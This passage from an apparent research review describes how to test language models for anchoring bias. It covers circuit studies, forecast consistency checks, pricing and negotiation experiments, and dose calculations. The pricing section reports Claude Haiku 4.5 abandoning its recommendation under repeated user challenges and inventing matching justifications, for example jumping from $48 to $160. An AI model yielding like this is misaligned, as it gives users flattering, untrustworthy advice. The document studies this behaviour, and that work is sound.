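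Restoring the anchor or the word "higher" or "lower" had an effect only in layers before the middle of the model. Restoring the model's own reply to the comparative question, "Higher" or "Lower", had almost no effect at any layer. The researchers conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning it happens early in processing.

That conclusion may go too far. A model's layers pass information from earlier words to the position where the model will write the answer. Once they have passed on the anchor, restoring the state at the anchor's own position changes little, even if later layers are still using the number. The experiment therefore shows where the model reads the anchor, which isn't necessarily where the estimate shifts. The measure also records changes in the probabilities in either direction, so it doesn't isolate a pull toward the anchor.

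In a June 2026 study, Owusu and colleagues used 100 questions and four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each question, they tracked the model's preference for the correct option over the option equal to the anchor. They then used a faster approximation of patching to estimate how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the change in that preference.

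To check the scores, they used the values from the prompt with Xs for only the top-ranked connections and the values from the anchored prompt for everything else. If those connections carry the anchor's influence, the preference should return to its unanchored level, and it mostly did. Sets of connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 would mean full recovery no matter how few connections they kept. Sets of whole components scored only 0.60 to 0.71 with the corresponding method. The influence therefore seems to depend more on particular routes through the model than on a few "biased" parts.

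Low and high anchors affected the model's estimates through largely the same connections. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and the connections found with one anchor worked almost as well for the other. Changing the model to block the effect of one anchor might therefore also reduce the effect of the other.

The routes transferred less well between versions of a model. In the base Qwen model, the top 5% of its own connections recovered 92% of the low anchor's effect. The top 5% from the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%, although the two versions shared about two thirds of their top connections. Anyone who reduces anchoring by editing particular connections would have to recheck the result after further training.

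The two studies agree only in part on where the influence acts. In the Llama models, the important connections mostly started in the earlier layers, as the SynAnchors result suggests. In the Qwen models, they were spread over the middle and later layers. So anchoring doesn't act mainly in the early layers of every language model.

The patching experiment was too small to show this by itself. It used ten questions, six comparative and four incidental, all of which the researchers had already classified as anchored. Even if all ten had shown the same pattern, it could plausibly hold for as few as three quarters of the model's anchored questions. More questions would narrow that range, but only testing other models could reveal a difference like the one between Llama and Qwen.

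The circuit study, with 100 questions and four models, is stronger evidence about 7- and 8-billion-parameter models answering multiple-choice questions. It may not apply to a frontier model that reasons at length and writes its own number. The study measures changes in a model's preference, which the connections explain well, but these changes track the actual shift in the average answer more closely in some models than in others. After a high anchor, the correlation between the two was 0.75 in the base Llama model but only 0.18 in the instruction-tuned version.

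### Why some tests find strong anchoring and others find none

The conflict between these results shrinks once we separate what the model knew from what the prompt implied about the number.

| Test | Could the model know the answer? | What the prompt implied about the number | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and Sun, GPT-4 | Unlikely, as it was a forecast | A named player's prediction | About 0.9 |
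| Lou and Sun, GPT-4 | Unlikely, as it was a forecast | A related fact | About 0.2 |
| SynAnchors comparative questions, Qwen3-235B | Sometimes | No stated origin | 0.32 |
| Jhang, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Usually | A reliable reference source | 0.43 and 0.49 |
| Jhang, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Usually | A random-number generator | −0.03 and 0.02 |
| Owusu and colleagues, four small models | Sometimes | A slot machine | 0.08 to 0.34 |

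The largest index was in a case where the model had little relevant knowledge and the number looked like evidence. The indices near 0 were for models that could usually answer correctly and were shown a plainly random number. Bose's experiment fits this pattern, with no anchoring on familiar facts and almost complete copying on invented quantities. Much of the "strong anchoring" in this literature may therefore be updating on a hint, sometimes by a reasonable amount and sometimes by too much.

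The last row is the clearest evidence of real bias. A slot machine can't provide information about the quantity, yet all four models' estimates moved toward its number, the instruction-tuned Qwen model's most of all. The number of options also affected the results. The instruction-tuned Qwen model moved toward both the low and the high anchor on 66% of questions when it had nine options, but on only 2% when it had two. A researcher who had offered two options would have concluded that this model doesn't anchor. Choices like this explain some of the remaining disagreement, as Vaccaro showed with 2,430 versions of one test.

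Newer models score lower on anchoring to irrelevant numbers, from 12.8% of incidental questions for GPT-4o to 5% for Qwen3-235B and then to indices near 0 for the models of late 2026. Models' knowledge also improved over this period, so the lower scores do not necessarily show that they have stopped anchoring. SynAnchors selected questions that the models of the time could not answer from memory. Jhang's test took 30 of its 50 questions from that set, but GPT-6.1 Sol already knew most of the answers in the test, which may explain its low index.

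None of these studies gives a precise figure for how far a plainly random number shifts a current frontier model's estimate when the model has to guess. The giraffe question would be a good first test, with the bet before it replaced by a number from a slot machine.

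## Testing probabilities

A tester can check a model's estimate of a river's length by looking it up, but there is often no known correct value for a probability. If a model gives a party a 30% chance of winning next year's election, nobody can check that figure today. Even the election result won't settle whether 30% was right, because events with a 30% chance do sometimes happen.

Probabilities are also bounded, so the log-odds index suits them. A stray percentage in the prompt already looks like an answer, so a model could copy the 70% from "battery at 70%" straight into a forecast, which it could hardly do with the number in "ticket 4417".

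### Judging answers by whether they fit together

*Consistency-based evaluation* tests whether a model's answers are compatible with one another. Software testers have long checked programs this way, and *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied the idea to models whose answers people can't verify. Each check is a rule about how the correct answers to related questions must relate to one another. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so its probability of surviving the group stage must be at least as high as its probability of winning. A model that breaks the rule is wrong on at least one of the questions, although the check can't show which.

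The simplest rule is invariance. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define it as

f(g(x)) = f(x) for every x

where x is the prompt, f(x) is the model's answer and g is a change that should make no difference. In an anchoring test, g inserts an irrelevant number. If the model's answers vary from one try to the next, f(x) has to mean their average or their whole distribution, because otherwise even two identical prompts would fail.

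*Coherence checks* compare the answers to different questions. The probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 100%, and a conjunction ("it rains and the match is cancelled") can't be more probable than either of its parts. The negation rule is an example of what Pres and colleagues call equivariance, where a change to the question should produce a particular change in the answer:

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

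Here g negates the question and g′ turns a probability p into 1 − p.

A coherence check can miss anchoring that an invariance check detects. Suppose a model gives an event 40% and its negation 60%, and a remark about a phone battery at 70% pulls both answers a tenth of the way toward 70%. They become 43% and 61%. An invariance check detects both shifts, and a coherence check detects that the sum is now 104%. If the battery were at 50%, the answers would become 41% and 59%. The invariance check would still detect the shifts, but the coherence check would not, because the answers still sum to 100%.

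Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on forecasting questions. The table gives the share of cases with a strong violation, meaning a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | Kind | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question leaves the answer unchanged | Invariance | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| An event and its negation sum to 100% | Coherence | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Forecasts of records and running totals never go backwards over the years | Coherence | 42.0% | 16.0% |
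| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | Coherence | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row looks worse than it is because the Bayes score is a square root, so a gap of 4 percentage points is enough to score 0.2. The first two checks require a gap of 20 points for the same score. When the researchers asked identical questions four times, random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations, so it explains little of the rewording result.

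A prompt that made GPT-4 consider each question together with its negation cut strong negation violations from 10.9% to 2.9%, but it didn't improve results on the other checks. Rewording violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

### Scoring a violation

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten checks and scored them all in the same unit. They imagine a trader who bets against the model at prices set by its own probabilities. If the probabilities are incoherent, some combination of bets makes money whatever happens, and the score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For an event with probability p and its negation with probability q, it is

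score = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Answers of 50% and 60% add up to 110% and score 0.010, which is a failure because the researchers count any score of 0.01 or more as one. Answers of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, so they also miss 100% by 10 points, but they score 0.057 because the same gap counts for more near 0% and 100%.

By this standard, o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the rewording checks on questions from forecasting websites. Some of these failures may come from random variation, so a tester should also score pairs of identical questions.

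The researchers then compared consistency with accuracy, which they measured with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The correlations below are between the profit-based violation score and the Brier score across the models tested.

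| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions generated from news |
|---|---|---|
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |

More consistent models were generally more accurate, but the strength of the correlation depended heavily on the check. Consistency under rewording, the check most like an anchoring test, predicted accuracy poorly on the news questions. The sample of models was small, and Paleka and colleagues note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. When they adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

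### Coherence in newer models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens.) Each model gave probabilities for 14 related events, one per session. The score is again a guaranteed profit, this time per dollar staked. A score of 0.05 means the 14 probabilities could be made coherent by changing each by at most 5 percentage points.

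Average scores ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a hundredfold difference, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Two models can therefore be almost equally accurate on average but differ greatly in how consistent their answers are with one another.

The researchers also added short irrelevant notes to the prompts for gpt-oss-120B. Most of the notes, including "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," made its forecasts significantly less coherent. One of the largest increases in incoherence came from a note in which the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%.

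Neither result is clear evidence of anchoring. A remark about having had coffee that morning also reduced coherence, though it contains no number. For each event, the user reported a gut feeling of 70% that it would happen in one session and 70% that it would not in another, so a model that sensibly gave each guess a little weight would produce incoherent forecasts. A cleaner test would change the battery level from 20% to 70% and compare the answers to the same question.

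Asking about related events together hides much of the incoherence in a model's probabilities. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. Jhang found a similar effect with conjunctions in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The conjunction's probability, relative to that of its less likely part, was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher when the model judged the statements in separate sessions. The same effect may explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most models, since its checks compare the possible outcomes of a single event. Users usually ask one question at a time, so separate sessions are the more realistic test.

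*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1's forecasts were far from coherent, even with web search. Its probabilities for an event and its negation should sum to 100%, but the sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points (root mean square). Adjusting the forecasts as little as possible to make them consistent improved the Brier score by only 2.8%, while a model trained to reconcile them using the reasoning behind each one improved it by 9.3%. An inconsistency shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but correcting it well requires evidence about which one.

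### One question with three kinds of percentage

Suppose a tester asks whether a central bank will cut its main interest rate at its next meeting, and the model's unanchored answers average 40%. The tester then adds one of three sentences, each in a version with 20% and a version with 60%:

- "My phone battery is at 60%."
- "The median forecast of 200 people on a forecasting site is 60%."
- "A busy prediction market puts the chance at 60%."

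In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 60 cents, the price implies a probability of about 60%.

The battery level should have no effect. The other two figures should move the forecast, by roughly these amounts:

| Source of the percentage | Forecast after 20% | Forecast after 60% | Correct index |
|---|---|---|---|
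| Phone battery | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Crowd median | 30% | 50% | About 0.5 |
| Market price | 27% | 53% | About 0.67 |

The weight of 0.5 for the crowd is a starting point. It is correct under the precision-weighting rule if the crowd and the model are equally accurate and make independent errors. The weight for the market comes from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which tested mixes of market prices and its own system's forecasts on 1,610 questions from busy markets. The mix with the best Brier score put a weight of 0.67 on the price, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.80.

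These weights will differ for other models and other sources. On a separate set of 76 market questions, Alur and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.074 for the median of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The market scored 0.097, and the median of a public survey scored 0.104. A crowd median therefore deserves more weight if the crowd has a good record, while a market price deserves less if it is old or comes from a market with few traders.

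The model must not see the figures being tested when it makes its baseline estimate. A model with web search might find the market price on its own, and adding that price to the prompt would then seem to have little effect. Alur and colleagues prevented this by blocking the main prediction-market sites.

The tester can be confident about the top row of the table but should treat the other two rows as rough. An index of 0.55 for the market is within the plausible range, but 0.05 would mean that the model had made almost no use of a good source.

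### Whether models give other forecasts the right weight

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, tested this with GPT-4 and Claude 2 on 31 questions from a forecasting tournament. Each model made a forecast, received the human crowd's median forecast and could then revise its own. The table gives average Brier scores.

| Model | First forecast | After seeing the crowd median | Plain average of model and crowd |
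|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models improved, but a plain average did slightly better. The difference was statistically significant, although the test treated three runs of each question as separate observations, which overstates the strength of the evidence.

The models also made larger revisions when their initial estimates were further from the crowd's, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87. These correlations don't show that the models moved by the right amount, because a model that always moved a tenth of the way to the crowd's estimate would have a correlation of 1.

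Once the outcomes are known, the tester can calculate the right weight. If w is the weight on the crowd or market and D is the average squared gap between its forecasts and the model's, then

Brier score of the mix = (1 − w) × model's score + w × crowd's score − w(1 − w) × D

best w = ½ + (model's score − crowd's score) ÷ 2D

The last term in the first formula is the benefit of averaging, which grows as the two sets of forecasts differ more. On the busy markets, the system of Alur and colleagues scored 0.126, the market 0.111 and the fitted mix 0.106. With a best weight of 0.67, these figures imply a D of about 0.045, so a plain average would have scored about 0.107, almost the same as the fitted mix.

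Alur and colleagues also put the market price directly into the prompt for the 76 market questions, where the price alone scored 0.096:

| Forecaster | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Model without web search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Model with web search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The model without search would have done better by repeating the market price. Averaging its original forecasts with the price would also have beaten it if the two typically differed by more than 11 percentage points, which is likely for a model that hadn't seen the news. The model with search used the price much better. Averaging would have beaten its score of 0.075 only if its original forecasts typically differed from the price by more than 25 points. These comparisons are rough because they rest on 76 questions, but they suggest that a model uses a market price better when it has good information of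 its own.

One way to deal with the remaining error is to let the model update on the market price and then average its answer with that price. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) does this for "mention markets", where people bet on which words a company will use in a call with investors. The method counts the price twice, which helps if the model gave it too little weight but hurts if the model had already moved far enough.

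### The model that always answers 50%

A model that answers 50% to every question passes every invariance check, because numbers in the prompt never change its answer. Paleka and colleagues point out that it also satisfies the coherence rules for negation and rewording. It fails other coherence checks, since its probabilities for three mutually exclusive outcomes would add up to 150%. But adding more coherence checks wouldn't catch every bad forecaster, because one who is certain of an absurd outcome can be perfectly coherent.

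Real systems can have a milder form of this fault. Yuan and colleagues tested a comparison method that used a language model without special training. The method removed every violation they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse.

An anchoring test on probabilities should therefore report accuracy alongside the index. The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy, but a measure of *discrimination* makes the fault easier to see. The simplest such measure is the average forecast for events that happened minus the average for events that didn't. Suppose three of ten events happen. A model that always answers 30% has a Brier score of 0.21 and a discrimination of 0. A model that gives 60% to the three events that happen and 20% to the rest has a Brier score of 0.076 and a discrimination of 40 points.

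Measuring discrimination also helps detect false improvements in the anchoring index. Suppose a new prompt moves every forecast halfway to 50%. A model that answered 60% after an anchor of 80% and 40% after an anchor of 20% now answers 55% and 45%. Its anchoring index falls from 0.33 to 0.17, but its discrimination also falls by half, and it is no better at ignoring the anchor.

Both measures require known outcomes, so the tester has to include some questions that have already been resolved, preferably after the model's training ended. If the model can search the web, it may find the answers. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results revealed something from after the forecast date, even with date filters. Their Brier score got only 0.55% worse when they assumed no skill on the questions with the most suspect results.

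For questions that won't resolve for years, the tester can at least check how much the forecasts vary between questions. A wide spread doesn't prove skill, but a model that gives nearly the same probability for every question isn't distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. In that case, a low anchoring index isn't evidence of good judgement.

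## Testing prices and valuations

A recommended price is harder to score than a forecast, which a tester can check against the outcome. The seller learns only how well the product sold at the chosen price, not how it would have sold at other prices. Most tests on prices therefore measure how far a price suggested in the prompt shifts the model's recommendation, and the tester has to judge whether the shift was reasonable. In practice, people who ask what to charge often mention a price someone else suggested.

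### One T-shirt and 350,000 recommendations

*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (Maxime Cohen and Eddy Hage-Youssef, McGill University, July 2026) is based on about 350,000 recommendations collected from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model played a senior pricing strategist and recommended a launch price for a premium T-shirt. The product brief placed the shirt among premium basics and gave a unit cost of $12, a target gross margin of at least 50–60%, and competitors' prices of $10–35 for fast fashion, $40–95 for premium basics and $100–180 for luxury basics. When the prompt suggested no price, the median recommendation was $65 for Claude and $58 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

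The researchers varied four things:

- **The suggested price.** One suggestion equalled the model's own median, and others were about 20% or 55% above or below it. The rest were $10, $160 and $1,000.
- **The source.** The suggestion came from an intern, a colleague, the user's manager, an unnamed consulting firm, McKinsey, "a previous analysis" or another language model.
- **The timing.** The model saw the suggestion either before its first answer or afterwards, as a challenge.
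- **The brief.** Two further versions contained less information.

They also tried Gemini 3 Flash but dropped it because its answers were unstable. That model had shown little systematic response to the suggestions, so results from the two remaining models may overstate how suggestible language models are in general.

### Suggestions before the first answer

Both models gave less weight to a suggestion as it became less plausible. The anchoring index, calculated from the average shifts that Cohen and Hage-Youssef report, was 0.45 for Claude and 0.69 for GPT-5.4 Mini when the suggestions were 20% above and below the median. It fell to 0.14 and 0.41 when they were 55% above and below. The $1,000 suggestion raised Claude's average price by only $0.48 and GPT-5.4 Mini's by $5.55. A sensible adviser would also distrust an extreme figure, such as the one in the misprinted newspaper report in the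 library example.

The source mattered too. These are the indices for the 20% pair:

| Source of the suggestion | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Another language model | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Colleague | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Consulting firm | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Manager | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| A previous analysis | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| McKinsey | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that Claude weighs suggestions by the credibility of their source, while GPT-5.4 Mini responds mainly to the price itself once that price differs from its own. The table shows a smaller contrast between the models, with a gap between McKinsey and the intern of 0.33 for Claude and 0.29 for GPT-5.4 Mini. The researchers' conclusion rests partly on GPT-5.4 Mini's answers after the $70 suggestion, which averaged $68 or $69 for every source. Those averages were already so close to $70 that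 a more credible source had little room to move them further toward it.

The suggestion equal to the model's own median helps separate the effect of the source from the effect of the number, because the number itself gives the model no reason to change its answer. Claude answered exactly $65 in 33% of runs without a suggestion, 68% when McKinsey suggested $65, and 24% when an intern did. GPT-5.4 Mini's average rose from $57 to $63 when an intern suggested $58, moving away from the suggestion.

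This upward drift also distorts comparisons with the baseline. Across all sources, GPT-5.4 Mini's average rose $11.42 after the $70 suggestion but fell only $4.51 after the $47 one, so the high anchor seems much stronger. The two shifts are almost equal when measured from the average after the $58 suggestion: $7.87 up and $8.06 down. Owusu and Feldman also found larger shifts after high anchors, and their baseline also had no anchor sentence at all.

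Giving the models less information raised their indices only slightly. One version of the brief replaced exact costs and margins with ranges, and the other left out the target margin and the cost of acquiring a customer. For the 20% pair, Claude's index rose from 0.45 to 0.49 with the first version and 0.51 with the second, and GPT-5.4 Mini's rose from 0.69 to 0.75 and 0.78. A rise makes sense, since an adviser who knows less should rely more on others. But both versions kept the competitors' prices, and the spread of the unanchored answers barely changed, so the uncertainty in the models' estimates may not have increased much. Removing the competitors' prices would be a stronger test.

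### Suggestions after the first answer

In the second design, the model first gave its own price. The user then replied, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and gave a suggested price and its source. If the model did not adopt the suggested price, the user repeated the challenge up to four more times.

The table compares the index when the suggestion came first with the index after a single challenge:

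| Pair of suggestions | Claude, before | Claude, after | GPT-5.4 Mini, before | GPT-5.4 Mini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% below and above the median | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| 55% below and above the median | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| $10 and $160 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Claude adopted the nearer suggestions almost every time, whoever had made them, and changed its reasons to match. In one conversation, it recommended $48 for a shirt as a competitive price for a premium basic. When told that an intern had suggested $160, it switched to $160, moved the shirt into the luxury tier and cited a gross margin of 92.5%. Claude made that switch in only 2.5% of conversations after one challenge, but the example shows why a fluent justification is poor evidence that a recommendation is independent of the suggested number.

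For GPT-5.4 Mini, suggesting $70 at the start raised the average answer by about $11, while one challenge raised it by about $4. When the suggestion came first, 85% of answers were within $2 of $70, but only 7% matched it exactly. After one challenge, 32% matched exactly, but most of the others stayed near the first price. Cohen and Hage-Youssef write that a challenge moved both models more than an early suggestion did, which is true of GPT-5.4 Mini's exact matches but not of its average.

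A rational estimator should reach about the same final price whether it sees McKinsey's figure before or after giving a first answer, because that answer adds no new information about the shirt. When the figure came after the first answer, Claude's index more than doubled and GPT-5.4 Mini's fell by more than half. Both models therefore handled the order badly, whatever the right price is. "Are you sure?" may signal that the user has good reason for doubt, which would justify a larger shift like Claude's but can't explain why GPT-5.4 Mini moved less.

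Repeated challenges widened the difference between the models. After up to five challenges, Claude had adopted the $100 suggestion in 99% of conversations, while GPT-5.4 Mini had adopted its equivalent, $90, in 11%. Neither model ever adopted $1,000.

Claude resisted $10 much more than $160. Of the conversations in which it had not adopted the suggested price after the first challenge, it was still resisting at the end in 87% of those suggesting $10 and 19% of those suggesting $160. The researchers call the two prices equally indefensible, but that seems wrong. Before other costs, the company would lose $2 on every shirt sold at $10 and make $148 on every shirt sold at $160, and the brief's luxury range includes $160. The $10 suggestion is also further from Claude's median of $65 in relative terms, at less than a sixth of it, while $160 is about two and a half times as much. Claude was not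 generally more open to high prices. After one challenge, it adopted $30 in 84% of conversations and $100 in 64%.

### Separating the number, the source and the challenge

A suggested price is an informative anchor, because the person suggesting it may know something about the product or its buyers. An index above 0 is therefore not necessarily an error. Claude's index was 0.30 when the suggestion came from an intern and 0.63 when it came from McKinsey. Those values could be about right, or Claude could be deferring too much to a famous name. Without a known correct price, we can't tell which from this experiment.

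The researchers attributed the same price to seven sources, so the design isolates the effect of changing the source, but not the effect of the number itself, because every suggestion had a source. The condition closest to a number alone, "a previous analysis", sounds like evidence and had almost as much influence as McKinsey. The study lacks a control in which the same figure comes from a source with no knowledge of the product, such as "A random-number generator with no connection to this product printed 78." Jhang used this kind of pairing for factual questions. The source selectivity would be the index for McKinsey minus the index for the random figure.

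Yielding to a challenge needs its own control. Every follow-up message combined an expression of doubt with a price and a source, so the experiment can't show whether Claude would also have changed its price after a bare "Are you sure?" Four follow-up messages would separate these effects. The averages below are invented:

| Message after a first answer of $65 | Average final price |
|---|---|
| "Please give your final recommendation." | $65 |
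| "Are you sure? Please give your final recommendation." | $63 |
| "An intern suggested $78. Please give your final recommendation." | $68 |
| "Are you sure? An intern suggested $78. Please give your final recommendation." | $77 |

Here the doubt alone lowers the price by $2 and the suggestion alone raises it by $3. The last message raises the price by $12. The two effects would add up to only $1, so the other $11 comes from the combination. An intern's suggestion has little effect on this model's price until the user also expresses doubt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* separates the request to revise from the earlier score in a similar way.

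All 350,000 recommendations also concern a single T-shirt, so they say little about how much the effects vary between products.

### Opening offers in negotiations

In a negotiation, the other side chooses the anchor in its own interest. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models bargain over 161 items from online classified ads. A seller and a buyer, each with a target price, exchanged up to 20 messages. In one condition, the researchers told the seller to open above its target. In another, they also warned the buyer about the tactic. Each condition had 322 negotiations.

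The table shows how much the agreed price rose, as a share of the gap between the two target prices. These figures are converted from the researchers' scores for the buyer. GPT-4o was the seller for the first two buyers, and Qwen2.5 was the seller for the other two.

| Buyer | Seller opens high | Seller opens high and buyer is warned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 22% |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 28% | 14% |
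| Qwen2.5 | 29% | 14% |
| QwQ (reasoning model built on Qwen2.5) | 18% | 0% |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. Their results for QwQ support this, but o1 did no better than GPT-4o unless it was given the warning. Reasoning may have mainly helped o1 act on the warning, though two pairs of models are too few to be sure.

Anchoring may not explain all of the increase in prices. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller's opening offer rose from $2,550 to $2,750, and the agreed price rose from $2,150 to $2,450. The agreed price rose by more than the opening offer, which suggests that the instruction also made the seller concede less. A cleaner test would give the buyer a scripted series of offers and vary only the first. Even then, some change in the agreed price would be reasonable, because an opening offer is evidence of what the seller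 hopes to get.

GPT-4o buyers paid more when the seller opened high, yet they rated the negotiation slightly better, 5.42 versus 5.30 on a seven-point scale. The researchers think the buyers saw the larger discount from the opening price as a success. An auditor therefore can't rely on asking a model whether it got a fair deal.

### Smartwatches, shares and houses

*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) describes a small test in which five models set the launch price of a smartwatch. Each model answered 20 times with a low anchor and 20 times with a high one. The anchoring index was 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar each gave a single price in all 40 runs.

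Those three results are weaker evidence of invariance than they look, because 40 identical answers to one question reveal little more than two would. Prices also tend to cluster at a few familiar values. If a model answers only with $199, $249 or $299, an anchor can move it toward $249 without changing its answer from $199. Testing many products would catch some of these shifts, because for some products the model would be close to switching between two price points.

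*Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (Schmitt, 2026) describes a study in which Stace Sirmans, Javad Keshavarz and Cayman Seagraves tested 48 models. They gave each model the information needed to value a stock and, in one version of the prompt, added that the shares had traded at $50 a year earlier. The old price influenced the valuations, but less so in newer models. According to LeCompte, in *AIs Only Human?*, the study used 25 pairs of prompts for each of 11 biases.

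The year-old price is arguably relevant, though Sirmans calls it irrelevant. Any valuation depends on uncertain assumptions about growth and risk, and an old market price reflects what many investors once assumed. It probably deserves a small weight even when a full set of accounts is available. The $50 would be more clearly irrelevant if it were presented as the price of the analyst's lunch.

The evidence on how irrelevant numbers affect house price estimates comes from people. Węgrzyn and Kuta (2024), in *The effect of anchoring bias on the estimation of asking and transaction prices*, found that randomly assigned numbers could shift estimates by up to 10.5% of the developer's asking price, or $42,000 for a flat listed at $400,000. A tester could repeat this with a model and, as a check, change the floor area in separate prompts. A model unaffected by the random number should still change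 its estimate with the floor area, since *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* found that models make effective use of features such as size and amenities.

### Auditing a valuation assistant

The following protocol works for an assistant that values products, companies or property. The tester should write down the expected results before starting.

1. Choose about 40 items of the kind the assistant will value, including some that sold after the model's training ended. Leave the sale prices out of the prompts, block any search that could find them, and collect baseline valuations.
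2. Set two anchors for each item, 20% below and 20% above the baseline median. Present them as the output of a random-number generator and calculate the index on a logarithmic scale. It should be close to 0.
3. Attribute the same two figures to a stranger, a colleague and an independent appraiser. The index should rise with the quality of the source. Use the known sale prices to check whether the suggestions get too much or too little weight.
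4. Repeat step 3 with the figures arriving after the first valuation, without any expression of doubt. A clear change in the index in either direction means that the order of the evidence is affecting the result.
5. Send the four follow-up messages from the intern example, adapted to each item, to separate the effect of the suggestion from that of the challenge.
6. Suggest a price that the file rules out, such as one below the cost of production for a product meant to make a profit, and challenge the assistant five times. Count how often it gives in.
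7. Report the share of exact matches alongside every average. After one challenge over the $70 suggestion, GPT-5.4 Mini's average was about $61, although most of its answers were either $70 or close to its first price.

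## Testing doses, prison sentences and grades

Unlike a price, a dose often has a single correct value, which anyone with the rule and the patient's weight can calculate. Prison sentences and grades are less exact, because the law and the marking scale each set a range. But two identical cases should still get the same result, so a tester can count a shift caused by an irrelevant number as an error.

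### A dose with one correct answer

Suppose the rule for a medicine is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, and a child weighs 20 kg. One dose is 15 × 20 = 300 mg. The tester gives the model the rule and the weight, asks for the dose, and adds one of three sentences:

| Added sentence | Should it matter? |
|---|---|
| "The child is in bed 28." | No |
| "The child in the next bed is getting 450 mg of this medicine." | No, because the prompt already gives the rule and this child's weight |
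| "The child's previous dose was 240 mg." | Not for the calculation, but perhaps for what to give now |

The neighbour's dose would be informative if the prompt left out the rule. For example, a dose of 450 mg for a neighbour who weighs 30 kg would imply a rule of 15 mg per kilogram.

The previous dose is harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant. At 15 mg per kilogram, 240 mg is the dose for a 16 kg child. If the child had it last year, they have probably grown since. If they had it this morning, someone may have recorded the wrong weight or lowered the dose on purpose. A careful model would still calculate 300 mg, but it would also point out the discrepancy. If the question is how much to give now, the answer also depends on the time of the last dose and the day's total, and it may be to give nothing yet. The tester therefore has to ask for either the calculation or the decision, and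 score the previous dose as irrelevant only when asking for the calculation.

A wrong answer can also help identify the error. An answer of 450 mg suggests that the model copied the neighbour's dose, while 420 mg suggests that it used the bed number as the weight, since 28 × 15 = 420. An answer of 320 mg after the sentence about the neighbour looks more like anchoring in the usual sense, a partial move toward the neighbour's dose.

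The anchoring index is a poor safety measure here because it is calculated from average answers, which rare but serious errors barely change. Suppose a model answers 300 mg in 99% of tries and copies the neighbour's dose in the other 1%. With neighbours' doses of 150 mg and 450 mg, the average answers are 298.5 mg and 301.5 mg, and the index is 0.01. The model would easily pass a test with a bound of 0.10, yet one answer in a hundred is 50% too high or too low. The tester should instead count the answers that fall outside a tolerance, such as 5% for rounding. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 answers with no errors.

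Current models can multiply 15 by 20, so most will probably pass the basic version. A harder version leaves out the weight, so the correct response is to request it. The tester can then check whether mentioning the neighbour's 450 mg makes the model more likely to give a dose without it.

### The nearest clinical evidence

Searches of PubMed and arXiv found no study from 2025 or 2026 that directly tests whether an irrelevant number shifts the dose a language model recommends. *CogBias* (2026) refers to 2024 work that showed anchoring in medical dosing, but the searches did not find that work. The studies below address related problems.

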